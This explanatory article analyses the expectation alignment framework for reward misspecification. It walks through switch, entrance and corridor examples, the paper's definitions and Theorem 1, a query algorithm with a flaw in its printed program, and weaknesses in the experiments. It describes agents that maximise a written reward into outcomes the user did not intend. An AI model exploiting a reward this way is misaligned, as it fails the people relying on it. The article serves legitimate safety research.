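# Expectation alignment: reward misspecification as a mismatch between what users expect and what agents do

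## Why can a reward that looks right to its author produce the wrong behaviour?

Expectation alignment is an AI safety framework for analysing objectives that go wrong. It applies to AI systems (agents) that act on a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent may be in, or to each action it may take there. The agent picks its actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error, works this way, and so do many planning programs. The user writes the reward function to get some result, but sometimes the agent collects the reward without delivering that result. Researchers call such a reward misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, trace the problem largely to what the user believes about the agent, and they base their definitions and an algorithm on that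 diagnosis.

In the paper's opening example, an agent can only press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more in either. The user wants the safe end state but has mixed up the switches. Suppose the user thinks the left switch is the safe one and writes a reward of one point for pressing it. The agent, which has correct information about the wiring, presses left, collects the point and ends up in the unsafe state.

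There is nothing wrong with what the user wants, and the agent is perfectly able to bring it about. Nor did the user make a slip in writing the reward, which would work if the wiring were as the user imagines. The fault lies in the user's picture of the agent. (One point for being in the safe state would have survived the mix-up, since the agent would have found the right switch for itself. A good deal hangs on that detail once Mechergui and Sreedharan turn the example into a proof.)

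### States, policies and occupancy

The usual way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process. This specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a start state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. A reward function completes the description. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Several policies can be optimal, and the agent may follow any of them.

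The switch story involves two such descriptions. The agent plans with one, the agent's model, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume is correct. The user has another in mind, the user's model. For simplicity, they assume that both models have the same states and start state, but the actions, their effects and the discount factor may differ.

To compare what a policy does in the two models they use its occupancy frequency, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

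x(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s at step t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares of all states sum to 1. In this example, γ = 0.9, the policy is "press left", and the agent stays for good in any end state it reaches. The agent spends only step 0 in the start state, so that state has a share of 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 is divided among the end states. The last column of the table assumes that the left switch is also unreliable and leads to the unsafe state only 80% of the time.

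| State | User's model | Agent's model | Agent's model, unreliable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The agent earns one point in each of the three columns, so the problem is visible in the occupancy frequencies but not in the total reward. The frequencies also offer a natural way to express what the user wanted, which was for the agent to spend some time in the safe state and none in the unsafe one.

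The choice also helps with computation. If x(s, a) is the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, the expected discounted reward is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by (1 − γ). This is linear in x, and so are the rules that any real policy must obey. A state's share must equal γ times the share of time spent on moves that lead into it, plus (1 − γ) if it is the start state. The safe state in the user's model satisfies this rule, since 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9. Finding an optimal policy is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. Mechergui and Sreedharan leave the factor (1 − γ) out of their program, so their frequencies sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The difference matters only when a requirement has a nonzero threshold.

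### Explanation run backwards

The idea of giving an agent a model of what the user believes about it came from research on explanation. In human-aware planning, designers expect their systems to deal with people and consider modelling those people as part of the design (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, 2024). Early work gave the agent a model of the person's goals and abilities. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes how the field later widened to include the person's mental model of the agent.

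An example from Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-aware AI*, shows what the second model is for. A user asks a robot for tea, and the robot pours cold water over the tea bag. The user is baffled because they do not know that the robot cannot safely handle a kettle but can heat the cup in a microwave. A good explanation supplies this missing information, so the user understands why the robot used cold water.

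Sreedharan attributes such confusion to three kinds of gap between user and agent. The kettle example shows a gap in knowledge of the task. The second is a gap in reasoning ability, which can exist even when both sides have the same facts, because people cannot follow every consequence of what they know and some machines plan poorly. The third is a gap in vocabulary. If a system cannot tell good tea bags from bad ones, the user has no way to ask it for the good ones.

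Suppose the robot makes the tea with poor tea bags from the next room. The user had not thought to mention quality, because the good tea bags were on a shelf right beside the robot. The user does not know that the robot cannot reach that shelf. This case has the same elements as the kettle case but needs the opposite remedy. An explanation would shift the user's expectations towards what the robot did, whereas here the robot should work out what the user expected and try to deliver it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) aims to "invert the process" of explanation, using the gap between user and agent to recover what the user meant. In this approach, the agent should match the expected outcome, but its steps may look nothing like the ones the user had in mind. This differs from explicable planning, an older branch of the field in which the agent imitates the behaviour that people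 expect of it.

Most of this research, like the switch story, deals with the knowledge gap. A review by Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan covered 46 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2023. The great majority modelled what people know, a few modelled how they reason, and the fewest modelled their vocabulary. Sreedharan concedes that alignment lacks methods for the reasoning and vocabulary gaps.

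Researchers took about two years to apply this inversion to reward functions. In *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, a position paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) criticized most solutions to value alignment for sidelining the human or making unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with machines. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) then published a first formal version, *Goal Alignment*, about users who state a goal instead of a reward. It appeared as a short abstract at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and as a full paper at the AAAI conference in 2024. They started with goals because other researchers had mostly blamed misspecification on the difficulty of writing reward functions, and they wanted to show that the problem persists even when the user only has to name an end state.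 The expectation alignment paper, published at NeurIPS later in 2024, applied the argument to reward functions.

### What earlier methods take for granted

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is one of three older approaches used here for comparison. It treats the reward function that the designer wrote as evidence about the true one. The written reward presumably works in the environments the designer had in mind. The agent infers which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one, and acts cautiously where those rewards differ.

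In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proposed in 2016 by largely the same researchers, a person and an agent play a game in which both are scored by the person's reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the agent has to learn it from what the person does. The original paper also included an algorithm for producing more informative demonstrations.

Querying about side effects starts from the opposite assumption, that the written reward is correct but the user has left out things the agent must not disturb. The agent works out which features of the world its plans might change and asks the user which changes are acceptable. Minimax-regret querying, a version from 2018, chooses its questions to limit how badly the agent could do in the worst case.

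None of these gives the agent an explicit account of the user's false beliefs about it. Inverse reward design comes closest, because it separates the environment the designer imagined from the one the agent encounters. But it still searches for a single true reward that fits both environments, and Mechergui and Sreedharan deny that one has to exist.

### How often experts get rewards wrong

The main evidence on how people design rewards comes from a 2023 study by Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world named Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming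 thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward, which was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Of the rewards participants submitted, 53% failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each reward and compared its performance with that of a policy computed for the plain measure of time spent not hungry, so the failures were not caused by agents learning badly. Many participants had written a reward that worked only in the easier layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when the two were in opposite corners.

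At some point, 83% of participants made the mistake of treating the four rewards as scores for how good each condition is. One of them gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The ranking seems reasonable, but an agent adds up its rewards. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, because walking to the food risks thirst. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

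Some participants also tuned their reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 on the true measure and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

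Mechergui and Sreedharan cite this experiment to show that misspecification is common even without bugs in the code, and it does show that. It is weaker support for the switch example, in which the user reasons correctly from a false belief. The participants knew what eating and drinking did, but they made a reasoning error about how an agent would respond to the reward values. The expectation alignment framework allows for both kinds of error, but the basic version of its algorithm assumes that the user correctly foresees the optimal policies in the model they believe in.

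People can also struggle to choose between ready-made rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) returned to Hungry Thirsty with 11 practitioners, who only had to pick the better of two rewards. When they saw only the rewards, they picked correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Their success rate rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of 12 sample runs agreed with an expert's, and to 95% when a chart was added.

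Writing a reward from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designers had seen the agreement score, and in 20% when they had not. The exact size of this gap deserves little weight because the groups had only six and five people. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what a group of five would produce if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

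Having a language model write the reward function does not remove the difficulty. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write reward functions for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving. The functions it wrote from an extremely detailed description of the intended reward were often no better aligned than those it wrote without one. Rewards learned from choices between pairs of imagined outcomes were much closer to the intended reward. A formula or Gemini 3 itself made those choices, so the study does not show how well people would make them.

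## When exactly is a reward misspecified, and can a better reward always fix it?

The reward in the switch story was clearly bad, but a general definition needs a way to write down what a user wants and a way to check whether the agent delivers it. Mechergui and Sreedharan provide both in six definitions. (They had posted the same framework as a preprint, Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*.) They write the user's model as Dᴴ (H for "human") and the agent's as Dᴿ (R for "robot"). Neither model includes a reward.

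### From expectations to misspecification

The basic unit is an expectation element:

e = ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩

Here Sₑ is a set of states, O is one of the relations <, >, ≤, ≥ and =, and k is a number from 0 to 1. The element constrains the total share of time that the agent spends in those states. The expectation set Eᴴ for the user of the switches has two elements, ⟨{safe}, >, 0⟩ and ⟨{unsafe}, =, 0⟩. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that people's wishes can be translated into this form, not that people think in such numbers. If the user cares about the order in which the agent visits states, each state can include a record of where the agent has already been.

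A policy π satisfies e in a model D if the relation holds for the occupancy frequencies computed in D:

e ⊨ π in D, if the sum of x(s) over all s in Sₑ stands in relation O to k

Whether a policy satisfies an element depends on the model used to evaluate it. "Press left" satisfies both elements in the user's model and neither in the agent's. An element can also be weaker than it looks. Pressing the left switch satisfies ⟨{safe}, >, 0⟩ even if it leads to the safe state only 20% of the time.

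The third definition introduces the planning function Pᴴ, which takes a model with a reward r and returns the set of policies that the user thinks the agent might choose. Pᴴ reflects any errors the user makes about how agents respond to rewards, such as those that participants made in the Hungry Thirsty experiment.

A reward r is human-sufficient if the user, given all these beliefs, would expect it to work:

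for every π in Pᴴ(⟨Dᴴ, r⟩) and every e in Eᴴ, e ⊨ π in Dᴴ

A reward of one point for pressing left passes this test. Oddly, the wording also makes every reward human-sufficient for a user who cannot foresee any policy, because Pᴴ may return an empty set.

A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if the agent could optimise it and still let the user down:

for some π that is optimal in ⟨Dᴿ, r⟩ and some e in Eᴴ, e ⊭ π in Dᴿ

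A single bad optimal policy is enough. Since the test uses the agent's model, a reward is misspecified only relative to an agent's situation.

Finally, a policy π is expectation-aligned if it meets every expectation in the agent's model:

for every e in Eᴴ, e ⊨ π in Dᴿ

This condition does not depend on the reward, so "Press right" is expectation-aligned even though it earns nothing under the reward the user wrote. If both switches led to the unsafe state, no policy would be expectation-aligned, and the agent would need to recognise that.

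Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why users specify a reward instead of handing over Eᴴ directly. First, a reward can be a few lines of code, while a list of requirements may have to cover an enormous or even infinite number of states. Second, the list would have gaps, because a user who thinks a robot cannot jump onto the table will not forbid it.

### Testing the proof

A better reward cannot always fix misspecification. For some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified (Theorem 1 of the paper), so no reward works in both models despite the user's false belief. This holds even if the user foresees only policies that are optimal in Dᴴ, so the misspecification can come entirely from false beliefs about the agent's actions.

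Some cases that no reward can fix are trivial, because no policy meets the expectations in the agent's model. In an interesting case, the user's model and the agent's model each have a policy that meets the expectations, but no single reward leads to both policies.

The paper's proof uses the two switches. It works if the agent can earn reward only by pressing a switch, because left must then earn at least as many points as right in the user's model, while right must earn more in the agent's model. But a reward of one point for each step in the safe state succeeds in both models. Stipulating that the agent has nothing left to do in the end states does not fix the proof. The paper computes a state's occupancy by adding up the agent's actions there, so an agent that spends time in the safe state must at least be waiting, and waiting can earn points.

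The preprint has a different proof sketch with the same problem. Sreedharan and Mechergui imagine a user who wants the agent to spend time in a certain set of states. In the user's model, some of these states are risky because the agent may slip from them into forbidden ones. In the agent's model, the other states in the set are the risky ones. They suggest that the user's model may require rewarding one part of the set and the agent's model the other part. However, a single reward works for both models if it gives a point for every state in the set and a large penalty for the forbidden states. The agent then finds the safe part for itself.

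This recipe works whenever the user wants the agent to spend some time in one group of states and none in another, as long as each model has a policy that achieves this. Many ordinary tasks fit this description, and so do the grid worlds where Mechergui and Sreedharan test their algorithm, in which the agent has to reach one goal state and avoid certain others.

Rewards for states hold up well for a more general reason. Many different rewards make the same policy optimal in a given environment, and some of them reward actions that are useful only there. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) showed that a learned reward can stay correct under every possible change in the effects of actions only if it depends on the state alone. The analysis assumes that a true reward exists, however, so it cannot settle whether one does.

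### An example no reward can handle

A made-up example shows that the theorem is still correct. Suppose a program sends each visitor to entrance A or entrance B. The user wants A to get a fair share of the visitors but not most of them, and expects an occupancy of A between 0.2 and 0.5. From the start state, the program can take action a1 or a2. Either action leads to A or B, where the program can only wait, but the user is wrong about the probabilities of reaching each entrance. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

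| Action | Chance of A, user's model | Occupancy of A, user's model | Chance of A, agent's model | Occupancy of A, agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| a2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Only a2 meets the expectation in the user's model, and only a1 meets it in the agent's. Now take any reward, with r₁ and r₂ for the two actions and r(A) and r(B) for each step at an entrance. The discounted number of steps at an entrance is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and a2 raises the chance of A by 0.3 in both models. The advantage of a2 over a1 is therefore the same in both:

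(r₂ − r₁) + 9 × 0.3 × (r(A) − r(B))

This number must be zero or more for the user to foresee a2, but negative for a1 to be the agent's only optimal choice, so no reward can satisfy both conditions.

This happens because total reward is linear in occupancy. Each extra bit of time in A is worth as much as the last, so a reward can favour more of A or less of A but not a moderate amount. The example also works without numerical limits. Suppose the user only wants each entrance to have some chance of being used. In the user's model, a1 always leads to A and a2 leads to either with equal odds. In the agent's model, a1 leads to either with equal odds and a2 always leads to B. Every reward again ranks the two actions the same way in both models, but only a2 meets the user's expectation in the user's model, and only a1 meets it in the agent's.

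The result depends on which kinds of reward are allowed. Mechergui and Sreedharan use rewards for states, or for actions in states. If the reward could also depend on where an action leads, the user could give one point when a2 leads to B and take one away when it leads to A. In the first example, a2 would then be worth 0.2 in the user's model and −0.4 in the agent's, while a1 would be worth zero in both, so each model would yield the right action. But a user would be unlikely to find this reward without knowing the agent's real odds.

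*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) contains a forerunner of the theorem. It gives an efficient method for finding a single reward that expresses a task in several environments, if one exists. Because one may not exist, a designer may need to know exactly which environment the agent will be in. The paper defines tasks by which policies or trajectories are acceptable or better than others, whereas in expectation alignment the desired occupancies stay fixed and the right policy can change from one model to the next.

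### The dispute over a "true" reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward for both models. To the user, the reward they wrote is the true one, because it produces exactly what they want in the world they believe in. The paper adds that this rules out inverse reward design, which searches for a single reward.

That is too strong a claim about individual cases, as the paper partly concedes. If a reward produces the same occupancy frequencies in both models, recovering the user's reward is enough. In the switch example, a reward of one point per step in the safe state produces the same frequencies in both. The paper could concede more, since the frequencies may differ as long as they stay within the user's limits.

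In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent also does not have to settle on one reward, because it infers a probability distribution over true rewards. It assumes that the chance of a designer writing a particular reward grows exponentially with the true reward an agent following it would earn in the environment she imagined. In the paper's main test, the designer's map has grass and dirt but no lava, so the reward she wrote is compatible with any penalty for lava. The agent plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and stays off the lava.

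Planning for the worst case can even lead to the right action in both models when no single reward can. In the entrance example, suppose an agent guards against two possibilities, that only time at A counts and that only time at B counts. It picks the action that maximizes the share of time at the less-used entrance, which is a2 in the user's model and a1 in the agent's. Inverse reward design would have trouble inferring this pair of rewards, though. The user wrote a reward that leads to a2, and a2 means more time at A in the user's model, so the agent would take this as evidence against the second possibility. The theorem is therefore a problem for inverse reward design, because the inference assumes that the written reward is a proxy for some true reward.

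The best reply is that the expectations may not be fundamental. Perhaps the user wants to limit traffic at A because the corridor behind it gets crowded. If the state description included crowding, a reward for keeping the corridor clear might work in both models. Similarly, if the program handled many visitors in a day and kept a tally, one could reward it for ending the day with the tally in the right range. On this view, there seems to be no true reward only because the description of the world leaves out what the user cares about.

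Research on learning from people's choices supports the reply up to a point. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model how people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Each stretch is scored by the reward earned in it plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow, which may be quite wrong. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom falsely believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons.

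Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, got a similar result from demonstrations. They inferred a person's false beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then used those beliefs to interpret behaviour on a new task. With simulated users, this recovered accurate rewards where the standard method failed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, proposed treating a person's feedback as a judgement of what they believe the AI did. If someone praises a robot hand because they believe it is holding a ball, when it is only in front of the ball, the system should learn that holding the ball is good. They proved that this can identify the person's values completely if the beliefs are known and varied enough.

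These results show that false beliefs need not hide a true reward, but not that a true reward exists. Marklund and Van Roy explicitly assume, as their first axiom, that some reward expresses the person's preferences. The entrance user breaks that axiom unless the states include more information. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a numerical utility from consistent preferences between gambles, but as *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, it does not imply that rewards of the usual kind can express every reasonable preference. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate proved that such rewards cannot capture some tasks that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk.

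Theorem 1 shows that a suitable reward may not exist for a given set of states and actions, which is a good reason not to base a general method on searching for one. But the theorem is not evidence that most users lack such a reward. The paper doesn't indicate how often real expectations resemble the entrance example, and its own test tasks don't resemble it.

### How the other two approaches fit

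*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also assumes a true reward, and it leaves less room for false beliefs. It defines a game with a single account of how actions change the world, which holds for both players. In one example, a person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, to show an agent which they value more. The agent can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The two players have different abilities, but the person knows what the agent can do. The game therefore cannot represent a user who has mixed up the switches.

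Side-effect constraints fit the framework more easily. Each one is an element of the form ⟨{s}, =, 0⟩ for a state the user did not mention. Whether the omission counts as misspecification depends on why the user made it. If the user thinks the robot cannot get onto the table, a reward that ignores the table can be human-sufficient, and the definition applies. If the user knows the robot can get onto the table but forgot to mention it, one of the optimal policies in the user's own model may cross the table, in which case the reward was not human-sufficient.

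### What the definition leaves out

By the paper's definition, only a human-sufficient reward, one that works in the user's own model, can be misspecified. A missing minus sign in the code can produce a reward that fails even there, and Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that they do not address mistakes in writing down or communicating a reward. The definition also leaves out a less obvious case, wishes that no reward can convey. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains an example, repeated in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). The acceptable policies take different actions in two states, the unacceptable ones take the same action in both, and no ordinary reward separates the two groups. A user with such a wish cannot write an adequate reward even for the world they imagine, so the definition does not cover any reward they write.

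The definitions also require some correspondence between the agent's states and the user's. A sufficient one maps every state in the agent's model to one state in the user's and leaves no user state unmatched. The user's model can then be coarser than the agent's, which causes a problem when the user has never thought of something. If a designer has no concept of lava, lava has to correspond to a state she does know, such as grass. No requirement in her terms can then forbid lava without also forbidding grass.

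The definition also treats each expectation as either met or violated, without distinguishing minor violations from severe ones. If the upper limit is 0.5, an occupancy of 0.51 is as much a violation as 0.9.

Expectation alignment also doesn't depend on whether the user's expectations are good. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat agreement with society's wider values as a separate problem, so an agent that carries out a burglar's plan exactly as the burglar expected counts as expectation-aligned.

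## How can an agent work out what the user expected, and how well does it do?

Since a suitable reward may not exist, the agent can look directly for a policy that meets the user's expectations, but it knows only the reward, not the expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for a common type of task, in which the user wants the agent to reach certain states and never enter certain others. A goal state s is written as the expectation element ⟨{s}, >, 0⟩, and a forbidden state s as ⟨{s}, =, 0⟩. The algorithm works out which states could be goals or forbidden, then looks for a policy that would be acceptable whichever of them really are goals or forbidden. It asks the user only if it finds no such policy.

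The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the user's model and that the user foresees exactly the policies that are optimal in that model.

### Reading expectations off a reward

The user wrote a reward that they thought would work. Under these assumptions, every policy that is optimal in the user's model must meet every expectation there. So if even one of those policies enters a state, that state cannot be forbidden, and if even one of them misses a state, that state cannot be a goal. Two sets of candidates remain:

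- **Candidate forbidden states:** no optimal policy in the user's model visits them.
- **Candidate goal states:** every optimal policy in the user's model visits them.

If some optimal policies visit a state and others don't, that state is in neither set, and the agent may use it freely. The two sets are sure to contain all the real forbidden and goal states, but they usually contain many harmless states too.

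Mechergui and Sreedharan reject the simpler approach of treating low-reward states as forbidden and high-reward states as goals, because people also use rewards to hint at how to do a task. People may also ignore states that they think the agent is certain to reach or can never reach.

The agent finds the candidates with linear programs over the occupancy shares x(s, a), using the user's model. An ordinary program first gives v\*, the highest reward any policy can earn there. The agent then runs two more programs for each state s. The first looks for an optimal policy that visits s:

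maximise Σ x(s′, a) × r(s′, a) + α × x(s), subject to Σ x(s′, a) × r(s′, a) = v\*

The constraint allows only optimal policies, and the term with α (any positive number) favours those that spend time in s. If x(s) is still zero, s is a candidate forbidden state. The second program searches for an optimal policy that never visits s, by requiring that the reward equals v\* and that x(s) = 0. If this program has no solution, s is a candidate goal. For a task with n states, the agent must therefore solve 2n + 1 programs before it starts planning in its own model.

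### A blocked corridor

Suppose a robot can reach a goal through a one-cell corridor, across a two-cell rug, or along three cells past a vase. It can also stay where it is. The user gives one point for each step the robot spends at the goal. The user believes the corridor is open, but the robot knows it is blocked. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy shares are as follows.

| Cell | Corridor route, user's model | Candidate for | Rug route, agent's model | Vase route, agent's model |
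|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | Goal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | 0.09 | Goal | 0 | 0 |
| Rug 1 | 0 | Forbidden | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rug 2 | 0 | Forbidden | 0.081 | 0 |
| Vase 1 | 0 | Forbidden | 0 | 0.09 |
| Vase 2 | 0 | Forbidden | 0 | 0.081 |
| Vase 3 | 0 | Forbidden | 0 | 0.073 |
| Goal | 0.81 | Goal | 0.729 | 0.656 |

In the user's model, the corridor route is the only optimal one, so the three cells on it are candidate goals and the other five are candidate forbidden states. The user may well object to the robot crossing the rug but had no reason to mention it, and a robot that only maximised the reward would cross it.

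The agent now needs a policy in its own model that visits all the candidate goals and avoids all the candidate forbidden states. The blocked corridor rules this out. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore let the program break requirements at a cost, by giving each candidate state a slack variable d(s) ≥ 0:

minimise Σ d(s), subject to
x(s) − d(s) = 0 for each candidate forbidden state
x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 for each candidate goal

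If the total slack is zero, the agent follows the policy it found. Otherwise, it asks the user about every state with positive slack, either "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?". If the user says yes, the agent treats the requirement as fixed, and if not, it removes the state from the list. The agent then solves the program again. Each round removes at least one candidate, so the process ends either with a policy or with fixed requirements that no policy can meet.

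### A flaw in the printed program

The last constraint, part of Equation 4 in the paper, rules out no policies, because occupancy and slack are never negative and so their sum is always at least zero. The fixed requirement for confirmed goals, x(s) ≥ 0, rules out none for the same reason. In the example, a robot that waits at the start forever avoids the rug and the vase and satisfies every constraint with no slack, so the algorithm would return this policy without asking the user anything.

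Theorem 2 of the paper does not rule this out. It states that if a policy satisfies all the candidate requirements, the slack will be zero. The algorithm needs the converse to hold, but zero slack does not guarantee that a policy satisfies them all.

A small positive bound ε fixes both constraints, which become x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for candidate goals and x(s) ≥ ε for confirmed ones. The bound is used because a linear program cannot handle the strict inequality x(s) > 0. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) had already required a minimum occupancy at the goal, noting that a robot told only to avoid doubtful changes could "simply stay in place".

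Mechergui and Sreedharan seem to have run a stricter program in their experiments than the one they printed. Their agent asked at least one question on average in every setting, but the printed program would rarely give it a reason to ask.

With ε = 0.01, the slack in the corridor example is as follows.

| Plan | Corridor | Goal | Rug or vase cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
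| Take the rug route at once | 0.01 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.181 |
| Take the vase route, but only rarely | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.0137 |
| Take the rug route, but only rarely | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0123 |

The last plan has the least slack. In it, the robot leaves the start with a probability of about 0.14% at each step, just enough to give the goal a share of 0.01. The corridor and both rug cells have positive slack, so the robot asks three questions. If the user does not need it to visit the corridor and does not mind it crossing the rug, the next round has no slack and the robot is done. If the rug is forbidden, the robot asks about the three vase cells. If those are forbidden too, it asks whether it has to reach the goal, and if the user says yes, it reports that there is no solution.

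The strange plan in the last row shows another weakness. An agent counts as visiting a state if it has any chance of getting there, however small. Once the user has approved the rug, setting off at once and hardly ever setting off both have zero slack. The program does not rank the first above the second because it no longer includes the user's reward. One remedy is to solve another program that maximises the reward among the policies with zero slack, which gives the direct route across the rug. Zhang and colleagues use a similar approach, in which the robot follows the best of the safe policies.

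The same definition is extremely strict for forbidden states. If every route carries a one-in-a-million risk of slipping into a forbidden cell, no policy satisfies it. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the time spent in unsafe states.

### The experiments

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. The states to avoid were random, and the user's model was slightly wrong:

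- **Walkway:** the user does not know about a movable walkway that the robot can use to reach some states easily.
- **Obstacles:** the user is wrong about the obstacles.
- **Four Rooms:** the user may think that the robot cannot use certain doors.
- **Puddle:** the user may be wrong about where different types of terrain are.
- **Maze:** the user may be wrong about which paths are open.

No people took part. When the agent asked about a state, the program looked up the correct answer. These are some of the averages.

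| Task and grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations the simplified inverse reward design broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 4×4 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Walkway, 11×11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11×11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6 |
| Four Rooms, 12×12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle, 9×9 | 3.14 | 42 | 0.9 |
| Puddle, 11×11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The agent asked about 12% as many questions as there were cells in the 11×11 Walkway, and 3% as many in the largest Four Rooms grid. Running time depended more on the size of the grid than on the number of questions. The 11×11 versions of Walkway and Puddle took almost equally long, although the agent asked six times as many questions in Walkway. This would make sense if most of the time goes to finding the candidates, which requires solving two programs for every state.

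The averages do not quite match the description of the experiment. Mechergui and Sreedharan report using five random instances for each grid size. An average of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2, but 12 of the 20 average question counts are not. For example, 14.25 would fit four instances and 4.44 would fit nine. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the averages leave out instances that the method failed to solve.

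The comparison with inverse reward design is weak. The original method, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, infers the true reward by judging how likely the designer was to write the reward she did. This takes a lot of computation because it means comparing that reward with all the others she could have written, and each comparison involves a planning problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped this inference. Their version gives a high reward to every candidate goal and a negative one to every candidate forbidden state, then finds the optimal policy. It therefore lacks the uncertainty about the true reward that makes the original method cautious.

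The simplified version has a defect in the corridor example. It treats the start as a candidate goal because every policy visits it. If all candidate goals carry the same reward, the robot earns the most by staying at the start, where it collects this reward at every step without crossing a penalised cell. The simplified version also could not ask questions, so an agent that could look up the right answers was bound to have an advantage. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends inverse reward design with questions to the user, would have been a fairer comparison.

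The other baseline, minimax-regret querying, solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes. Zhang, Durfee and Singh designed it in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* for an agent that already knows a safe policy and may ask the user one question, about up to k features of the world, to find a better one. The method first computes the best safe policy for many combinations of permitted and forbidden changes, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each relevant feature. They tested it on a 6×6 grid with ten carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. Mechergui and Sreedharan marked every feature as unknown, which makes the method as slow as it can be.

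The same three researchers had already published a better-matched method in their 2020 paper. They state that their earlier algorithm does not apply when the agent knows no safe policy, and present a new one for that case. It is designed to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one of their examples, a robot has two routes, which share one doubtful feature and each have another of their own. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when the robot starts with the feature most likely to be allowed. They ran a faster approximate version on a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets. The slack program instead minimises time in doubtful states, which does not necessarily minimise the number of questions. The expectation alignment paper does not include the 2020 method in its comparison.

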